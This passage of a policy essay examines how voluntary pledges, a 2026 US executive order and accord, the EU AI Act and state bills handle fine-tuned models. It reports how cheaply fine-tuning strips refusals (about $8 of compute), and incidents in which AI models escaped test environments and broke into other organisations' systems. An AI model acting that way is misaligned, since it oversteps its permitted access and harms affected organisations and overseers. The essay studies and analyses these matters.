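Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says the draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days.

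OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Outsiders have had no way to check what that involves. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether a company that joined could also share its models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

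Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is somewhat persuasive even though the order rules out compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. A developer that saw this might reasonably have decided that refusing a voluntary review was risky. If so, companies may cooperate well, but this would be evidence that existing law is effective rather than that voluntary promises are.

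### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

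The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
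4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 and Seoul pledges. Their absence matters for modified models because both run large cloud services where customers use and adapt other companies' models. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Hugging Face.

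The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December after meeting a government task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
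| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check progress |

A company can meet all three December deadlines by naming a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan. The January standards could be stricter, but each company sets its own. Under the last item, a company only has to try to hold a meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could be on schedule in February 2027 before anyone has tested any of its controls.

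The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which creates a faint threat of legislation. But according to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. A company that sees almost no chance of a binding federal rule has little reason to do more than it would have done without the accord.

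Even the signatories and their allies disagree about how much the accord has settled. Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the accord as a success in itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same.

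### The dispute over who checks the auditors

The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit a developer, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the largest risks. Customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

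Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, published methods, and outside review of the auditors' work. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter requirements could bring it business. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it fits the evidence from the chemical industry, where compulsory certification had no detectable effect on emissions.

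Others put more weight on getting started. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as in many ways a positive step and a path towards a self-regulatory standard, but accepts that it leaves questions open. Detailed requirements also have drawbacks. Desai herself warns that smaller developers will not be able to take part if audits become too expensive. A strict standard could also shut out small groups of technical specialists, who may be better than an accounting firm at finding out what a model can do.

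For modified models, the scope of an audit matters more than the auditor's formal qualifications. An auditor might confirm that an open-weight model refuses harmful requests on the day the company releases it, but someone can remove that refusal soon afterwards, as experiments by Hossain and colleagues showed. Even an independent auditor would miss this problem without trying to fine-tune the model.

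### What the pledges cover on modified models

None of these pledges contains a specific promise about what happens when someone else modifies a model, though parts of them touch on the subject.

The 2023 commitments protect only weights that are "proprietary and unreleased", so Meta broke no promise by publishing the weights of its Llama models. The commitments also cover only new models more powerful than the best existing ones or, for the companies that signed in September, than the company's own best model. A small model that loses its safeguards in fine-tuning would not be covered. The companies did promise to share information about attempts to get round safeguards, which could include hostile fine-tuning. But none of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the commitments concerns how customers fine-tune a model or what a developer should tell them about the risks.

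Some of the signatories were closer to modifiers than to upstream developers. Wang and colleagues note that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for companies that mostly do not train models. They recommend separate commitments for each layer of the supply chain. Companies that adapt models could instead pledge to compare a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. Fine-tuning is foreseeable, but under the text each company can decide whether to consider it. Anthropic's 2024 framework covered it, calling for tests on versions of a model without safety training and for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. This is a sensible way to allow for later modifications, though Anthropic's models are closed and the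 company can also monitor how customers use them.

The best example of a company testing the risks of modification came in August 2025, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights. It had postponed the release the month before to allow more safety tests. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. The altered model did not reach the level that OpenAI's framework defines as high risk, and in most tests it did worse than o3, a closed model the company already sold. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method and published the research.

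OpenAI tested its open-weight model almost exactly as NIST's draft guidance recommends, although no law required it to. However, OpenAI was judging its own model, and later techniques might bring out more capability than its researchers did. The test also focused more on added capability than on the loss of safeguards, which OpenAI assumed an attacker could remove.

The 2026 arrangements add little on modification. The June order contains no provision on fine-tuning, released weights or downstream developers. The government could use its 30 days to find out what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning, which for an open-weight model would be the last chance to learn this before release. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether the government does this. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but like the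 criminal laws discussed earlier, this provision is aimed more at the attacker than at whoever adapted the model.

Mascellino and Duball do not report any term in the September accord that covers fine-tuning or models whose weights are public. Under the accord's first layer, companies should monitor their models during deployment, but they cannot do this for models that people have downloaded.

| Scheme | What it asks that bears on modification | What companies are known to have done |
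|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Protect unreleased weights and share information about attempts to get round safeguards | Eleven of 16 published no evidence of securing weights |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Assess foreseeable misuse | Some companies test fine-tuned versions, and OpenAI narrowed its rule on this in 2025 |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Nothing specific, though reviewers could test altered versions | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished |
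| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | No reported term | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

The companies that have signed are also no longer the main source of models for people to modify. Among the developers of the three leading open-weight models named earlier, Zhipu (GLM) signed the Seoul commitments, but Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) did not. None of the three joined either White House agreement. Even if the American companies complied fully, these commitments would not cover most of the strongest open-weight models.

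### The case that the pledges changed conduct

The dates of the safety frameworks are the best evidence that a pledge made a difference. Only three of the Seoul signatories had a framework before the summit, and 12 had one ten months later. Several frameworks appeared just before the deadline, and Amazon and xAI published theirs on the day the Paris summit opened. Companies writing these documents for their own reasons would probably have published them at scattered times.

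The frameworks have also led companies to add safeguards they had a commercial reason to avoid, since such safeguards take computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Both companies had written their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, however, so these decisions are better evidence for the value of a framework than for the value of a promise to governments.

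A public promise also gives critics something specific to hold a company to. Because xAI had named a date for its framework, the Midas Project could say that the company was late. xAI eventually published a finished framework. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google could quote a commitment that it had signed. Without the pledges, the critics would have had only a general complaint about secrecy.

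The 2023 commitments may have helped in a similar way. Signatories agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing information, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum within days. The forum has since published advice on how to write a safety framework, the kind of shared learning that King and Lenox thought could make self-regulation work. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. This type of cooperation was part of the pledge, though nobody can say whether the companies would have agreed to it anyway.

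Voluntary commitments can also make it easier to write laws. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Legislators had working examples to build on because companies had already written frameworks voluntarily. The law also makes it harder to tell whether companies are keeping their voluntary commitments, since a company that publishes a framework in 2026 may be doing so because the law requires it.

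### The case that they did not

Sceptics can still argue that the companies mostly did what suited them. Compliance with the 2023 commitments was highest where companies gained from it, as in describing their models' abilities, and low where a promise brought costs or outside scrutiny. The one apparent exception is identifying AI-generated material. Companies whose models generate such material scored well, but many of them were already working together on an industry standard. The pattern was similar under Responsible Care, which probably reduced accidents but not pollution.

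Companies published documents in response to the Seoul deadline, which is easier than delaying or withholding a model. No company is publicly known to have abandoned a model because it could not bring the risk below a Seoul threshold. Perhaps no model has been dangerous enough, or perhaps a company abandoned one without announcing it. But the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies are likely to revise a promise when keeping it could hold them back while their rivals carry on.

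The events that led to the September 2026 accord are also awkward for supporters of voluntary pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had all signed both earlier pledges, had disclosed cases in which their models went beyond a test environment, in some cases entering other organisations' systems without permission. On the day of the accord, as Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that account is right, the company's earlier promises to test its models did not lead its leaders to heed warnings from their own staff.

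Those incidents do not prove that the pledges had no effect, because more might have happened without the pledges. Disclosing them is the sort of openness the companies had promised, but a company may also disclose an incident because the victim has found out or because it fears a lawsuit. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors of unpredictable legal claims. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risk.

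The sceptics' case is stronger on modification because the companies promised so little about it. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was useful, but no pledge specifically required it. OpenAI could skip the test for its next open-weight model and still claim to have kept its word to the White House. Nobody has asked the companies for a more specific promise, such as publishing the results of a standard fine-tuning attack before each open-weight release. Outsiders could check that promise by downloading the model and running the attack themselves.

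## What binding rules on modification require and cost

A government could require every open-weight release to undergo the fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It could also place duties on the people who modify models, as the European Union's AI Act does. Under the Act, someone who changes a model enough takes on legal duties like those of the company that trained it, though these duties currently apply to very few modifiers.

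### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act regulates the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model but sets no threshold for when it does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

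Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

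Significant change is hard to measure, so the Commission uses computing power as a sign of it. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| Original model | Operations used in training | A third of that figure | Limit if the figure is unknown |
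|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Just large enough for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten times larger | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In the first and last rows, the limit is ten times stricter for a modifier who doesn't know the figure, so large modifiers have a reason to ask for it.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier. The guidelines suggest that this may depend on who controls the weights.

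The new provider's duties depend on the type of model and its licence.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | The same under a free and open licence | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
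| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification and the data used for it, so the new provider does not have to reconstruct how someone else trained the original model. The systemic risk duties, however, apply to the modified model as a whole.

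### Why a dangerous fine-tune falls below the line

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its training took just over 10²⁵ operations. Someone wants to remove its safeguards by training it on 10,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this fine-tune takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

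The limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 550,000 times as many as removing the safeguards takes. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, removing the safeguards costs about $8 in computing power and reaching the limit costs about $4.6 million. Real projects cost more because people repeat runs and waste capacity, but that hardly affects a gap this large. Even a fine-tune that used 1 percent of the computing power used to train the original model, more than most of those Davidson and colleagues studied, would reach only a thirty-third of the limit.

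The Commission chose this measure because computing power is fairly easy to estimate and rises with the amount of new data, which is what the documentation and copyright duties are about. Setting the limit relative to the original model also treats large and small models alike. But computing power isn't a good measure of lost safeguards, since a small amount of data can remove them.

A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from an advanced model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing power it took. The guidelines allow this argument because they call the one-third test only "indicative". However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark. The guidelines note that few modifications do so today and describe the test as mainly forward-looking.

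Hacker and Holweg would keep a computing threshold but add a check on whether the change introduces or amplifies a risk. Under their proposal, the $8 fine-tune could make whoever did it a provider. Their test would fit the danger better, but modifiers could no longer tell from a simple calculation whether the law applied to them.

### Who is responsible for smaller changes

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep a model compliant when a modification stays below the limit. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick interprets this omission to mean that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick therefore advises providers to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for fines in their contracts,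 and to limit which modifications customers can make.

Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier must add up successive changes. If four companies in turn each trained a model further, using a tenth of the computing power that went into training the original, the final version would have had 40 percent more training than the original, but no company would have passed the one-third threshold.

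Other parts of the Act regulate products built on a model, however much computing power the modification used. A company that fine-tunes a model to judge whether people can repay loans, as in the earlier example, is building what the Act calls a high-risk system. It will have to manage risks, check its data and arrange human oversight. The coaching company's app would probably not be high-risk, so its main duty would be to tell users they are talking to an AI.

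### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as lending from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A lender whose modified model discriminates will therefore be subject to discrimination law well before the high-risk rules apply.

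The regulation also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A company may not supply a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it if the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The bans could apply to services like the image-editing Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin studied, even if nobody had used any computing power to modify the models behind them.

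The bans show that lawmakers can define a duty by what a system does and which precautions it has, rather than by the size of a modification. They also limit what an upstream developer must prevent. According to the regulation's recitals, precautions must withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". A developer therefore has to stop simple prompting tricks, but apparently does not have to build an image model that nobody can retrain. Anyone who retrains the model and supplies the result as a product can themselves break the ban.

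### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but those that refuse, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

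This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of the voluntary pledges described earlier. A company that leaves the Code still has the duty, and a regulator can investigate how the company meets it. Officials can also make a general commitment specific enough to check. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does this for a commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It provides a detailed checklist and explains how to divide the work between those who oversee risks, own them, monitor them and independently check the results.

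The Code also addresses modification more directly than the White House or Seoul commitments did. Under the Code, developers should use fine-tuning when they test what a model can do, and should build safeguards that can withstand attacks, including hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Nobody yet knows how to fully meet the second expectation for an open-weight model, so the Commission will have to decide whether to accept a warning and a published test result instead, or to insist that the developer not release the model.

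### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen these requests at first hand but also earns money from companies that need help with them.

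The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other developers' models. A company that fine-tunes a model could use the third channel to report an upstream developer that withholds legally required documents, whereas under voluntary guidance it could only ask for them.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of such requests. None of the reported steps concerns a modifier, which is unsurprising because few modifiers meet the one-third test.

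### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that came close to becoming law, included an explicit rule on fine-tuning. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both its model and modified versions of it from causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

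SB 1047 would therefore have settled who is responsible for the $8 fine-tune, which the EU guidelines leave open. Responsibility would have stayed with the original developer, provided its model was large enough to be covered. That would have given developers a strong reason to test, before publishing a model's weights, how easily others could make it dangerous. Critics objected that developers would also have had to answer for the actions of strangers they could not control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous.

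A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires much less. The law counts later fine-tuning towards the total but covers only developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, that much computing power, so it doesn't cover a company that makes a modest change to somebody else's model. Covered developers must publish a report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. These documents can help modifiers understand a model, but the law doesn't require modifiers to do anything with them.

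The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it is aimed at the largest developers, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

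*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

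The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

These provisions deal mainly with the companies that develop frontier models. An approval rule could still do a lot to address the risks of modification if the regulator required evidence of what fine-tuning could do to an open-weight model before deciding whether to approve it. The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act would raise a harder question. If someone removes a model's safeguards and the model then attacks a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whether the original developer is responsible for the unintended attack.

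### A narrower duty on modifiers

Williams and colleagues outline a scheme that would cover only people who modify a model the law already regulates. It does not depend mainly on computing power. A modifier would have duties if they intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or had another reason to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk.

That second test is meant to catch dangerous changes that leave the safeguards alone. Regulators could list signs of such a risk, such as an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a large improvement at tasks used in a high-risk field, or heavy use of computing power. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a computing limit as high as a tenth of the threshold for regulating the original developer. If that threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁴.

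A covered modifier would have to register and describe the model, the change and its purpose. They would also have to show either that the change does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they have dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. The law could exempt modifications of a model whose developer has shown that it is harmless even without safeguards.

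A security firm that removes refusals from a powerful model to test its clients' systems would have to register and show that it controls access, and it could probably do both. A hobbyist who removes refusals from the same model and posts it for anyone to download would find it much harder to show control over access, because nobody can restrict who uses a public file.

Malicious modifiers will not register, but failing to register would itself break the law. An authority could therefore act against them before anyone was hurt, without having to trace an injury to the modification. Neither guidance nor negligence law gives anyone that power. Hosting platforms could also ask for a registration number before accepting a version of a regulated model with its safeguards removed.

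The scheme mostly does not cover careless modifiers. The coaching company did not know that its training had weakened the model's safeguards, so it did not alter them knowingly. A warning from the upstream developer could bring the company within the second test. But a developer worried about lawsuits might warn that any fine-tuning can be dangerous, and if that were enough, the scheme would cover everyone who modified that developer's model. Only specific warnings should therefore count, such as one about a particular kind of data or a measured fall in refusals.

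Lawmakers who want to reach careless businesses could add a much smaller duty to compare a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning and keep the results. A company that did this would know whether it had weakened the safeguards and could not claim ignorance. But a duty can be too weak to help, and one that covers only modifiers may reduce safety if upstream developers respond by doing less to make their models safe.

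### The burden on small firms

Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for firms of any size, so it burdens small firms more. Williams and colleagues warn that some small firms might leave the market or never enter it, while others might ignore the rule because they expect nobody to check.

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act date from 2021 and concern high-risk products, not the modification of models. The Commission paid for a study to support its own proposal. The study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a quality management system would cost a company between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used such figures to warn that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 percent of its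 profit. CEPS researchers replied that many firms already had a quality management system and that most AI would not count as high-risk.

These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of a duty to register and run a test. Williams and colleagues list the economic effects of rules on modification among the questions that still need study. The content of the duty matters more than whether it is binding. The coaching company, with $2 million in assets, could afford the $5,000 safety test described earlier, but a $200,000 quality system would use up a tenth of those assets.

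Lawmakers can keep costs down by limiting paperwork to the modification, as the EU does, and by providing a free standard test. Hacker and Holweg would also let small companies follow simpler procedures while keeping them fully liable for harm. Penalties can also be scaled to company size. The maximum fine for practices banned by the Act is normally the higher of €35 million and 7 percent of turnover, but for smaller companies it is the lower of the two, so a business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

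However, exempting small firms completely would be a mistake. Stripping a model's safeguards takes very little money or staff, so an exemption based on size would cover many of the people whose modifications matter most.

### Regulators' capacity

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each of them examined one model a week for 45 weeks a year and did nothing else, the unit would need four years to cover the 6,500 openly labelled stripped models that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face, and more would appear in the meantime.

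National authorities matter for modifiers because they oversee most AI products built on somebody else's model. The AI Office has sole charge of a product only if the same company or group made both the product and its underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, according to a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

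An authority can also know too little. The same report quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers told EU leaders in a letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and asked for staff who could verify claims about computing power and test results.

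Most of these problems are reasons to keep a rule on modifiers narrow. Many of the stripped models on Hugging Face are small, and a duty limited to versions of the most capable models would leave far fewer to examine. The Commission can already appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. Registration would take the authority little work if it examined only the riskiest entries and a random sample of the rest. Williams and colleagues warn that requiring full safety assessments from many more companies could lower the quality of those assessments, because there may not be enough experts to write or review them.

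### Useful changes that upstream developers might forbid

If the law holds an upstream developer responsible for what its customers do, the developer may find it easiest to forbid most modifications. A hospital might then be unable to adapt a closed model to its patients and have to rely on whatever version the developer sells. Developers might also store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring misuse. The contract terms that Orrick recommends would shift much of the legal risk onto customers, and a small company has little power to refuse them.

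Rules can be written to make a ban less attractive. A developer that has tested its model against standard fine-tuning attacks, published the results and acted on them should not have to answer for every unusual change a customer makes. A regulator could ask developers to offer wider permissions to customers they have vetted, and to give reasons when they refuse. It would still have to watch for companies that set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning they are not allowed to do themselves, a loophole that Williams and colleagues identify. It could close this loophole by holding the whole corporate group responsible.

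A restrictive licence can disqualify an open-weight model from the EU's exemption from some duties, which covers only models that anyone can use, change and share. But the Commission's guidelines allow a licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, so a developer can prohibit dangerous modifications without losing the exemption.

### Open-weight models from abroad

The AI Act applies to any provider that supplies a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as supplying it. The developer of a Chinese model with systemic risk must therefore appoint a representative in the EU, even if it gives the model away. If the developer refuses, the Commission can restrict the model's distribution and perhaps impose a fine, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

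A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider, even if it has not changed the model. This makes someone within reach of the law responsible. But a small company cannot describe training data it has never seen, so for many businesses the rule amounts to a ban on using the model. These businesses would be at a disadvantage to foreign competitors that can use it freely, and some might move abroad.

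A more workable rule would require such a company to do only what it can do itself, such as test the model it has and document its own changes. Governments could place the remaining duties on cloud hosts and model repositories, which have the money to test the most popular foreign models and can stop offering one that fails. Someone determined to run a dangerous model on their own computer could still get a copy. But businesses and casual users mostly rely on the large hosts, so a duty on those hosts could reach them without the original developer's cooperation.

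## Why a weak rule on modifiers alone can reduce safety

A rule that covers only the companies that build on a model also affects the model's original developer. If the law ensures that those companies will make the final product safe enough, the developer has less reason to spend money on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that the product can end up less safe than with no rule at all. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research in July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). That headline is broader than the result, which depends on whom the rule covers.

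### The fine-tuning game

The game has two players. An upstream developer builds a general model, and a specialist then adapts it for a field such as law or health care. They share the revenue from the finished product.

- β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches.
- β₁ is the final level, after the specialist's work. It cannot be lower than β₀.
- *r* is the revenue that each unit of final safety brings in.
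- δ is the developer's share of that revenue, between 0 and 1. The specialist gets the rest.
- *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety work is for the developer and the specialist.
- θ is a floor, the lowest level of safety the law allows. The developer and the specialist can have different floors, or none.

Each player's gain is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

Developer's gain = δ × *r* × β₁ − *c*₀ × β₀²

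Specialist's gain = (1 − δ) × *r* × β₁ − *c*₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Cost rises with the square of the improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. The government first announces any floors. The developer then invests, and it can predict how the specialist will respond. The specialist invests last. Either the developer or the specialist can walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

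### A worked example

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the players split the revenue equally. With no floors, the specialist always adds 0.25 to the safety level it receives, because any further improvement would cost it more than it earns. The developer brings safety to 0.25 for the same reason, and the specialist then raises it to 0.5. Each player gains 0.1875.

Suppose the government sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, a level the product already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even when starting from zero. If the developer invests nothing, it loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its gain rises to 0.245. The specialist makes the entire safety investment for a gain of only 0.0049, and final safety falls to 0.49.

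That drop is small, but a lower floor can reduce safety further. With a floor of 0.38, the developer still invests nothing and final safety falls to 0.38. A floor of 0.375 or less has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it.

Laufer and colleagues give the results for no floors and for floors of 0.5 and 1 together. The other rows in the table follow from their formulas, with revenue still split equally.

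| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Safety after developer's work | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

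A strict floor on the specialist alone does raise safety. The developer then has to do just enough of the work to keep the specialist from leaving, and takes all the profit. Floors of 0.5 and 1 produce the same final safety and leave both players better off than without rules.

### Why a promise is not enough

Even if both players gain from reaching a safety level of 1, a voluntary agreement to reach it would fail because the specialist does better by breaking it. Suppose the developer promises to reach 0.5 and the specialist promises to bring the product to 1. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the specialist gains 0.25 if it keeps its promise and 0.3125 if it stops at 0.75. Stopping there would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it gets with no agreement, so the developer never makes the larger investment needed to reach 0.5.

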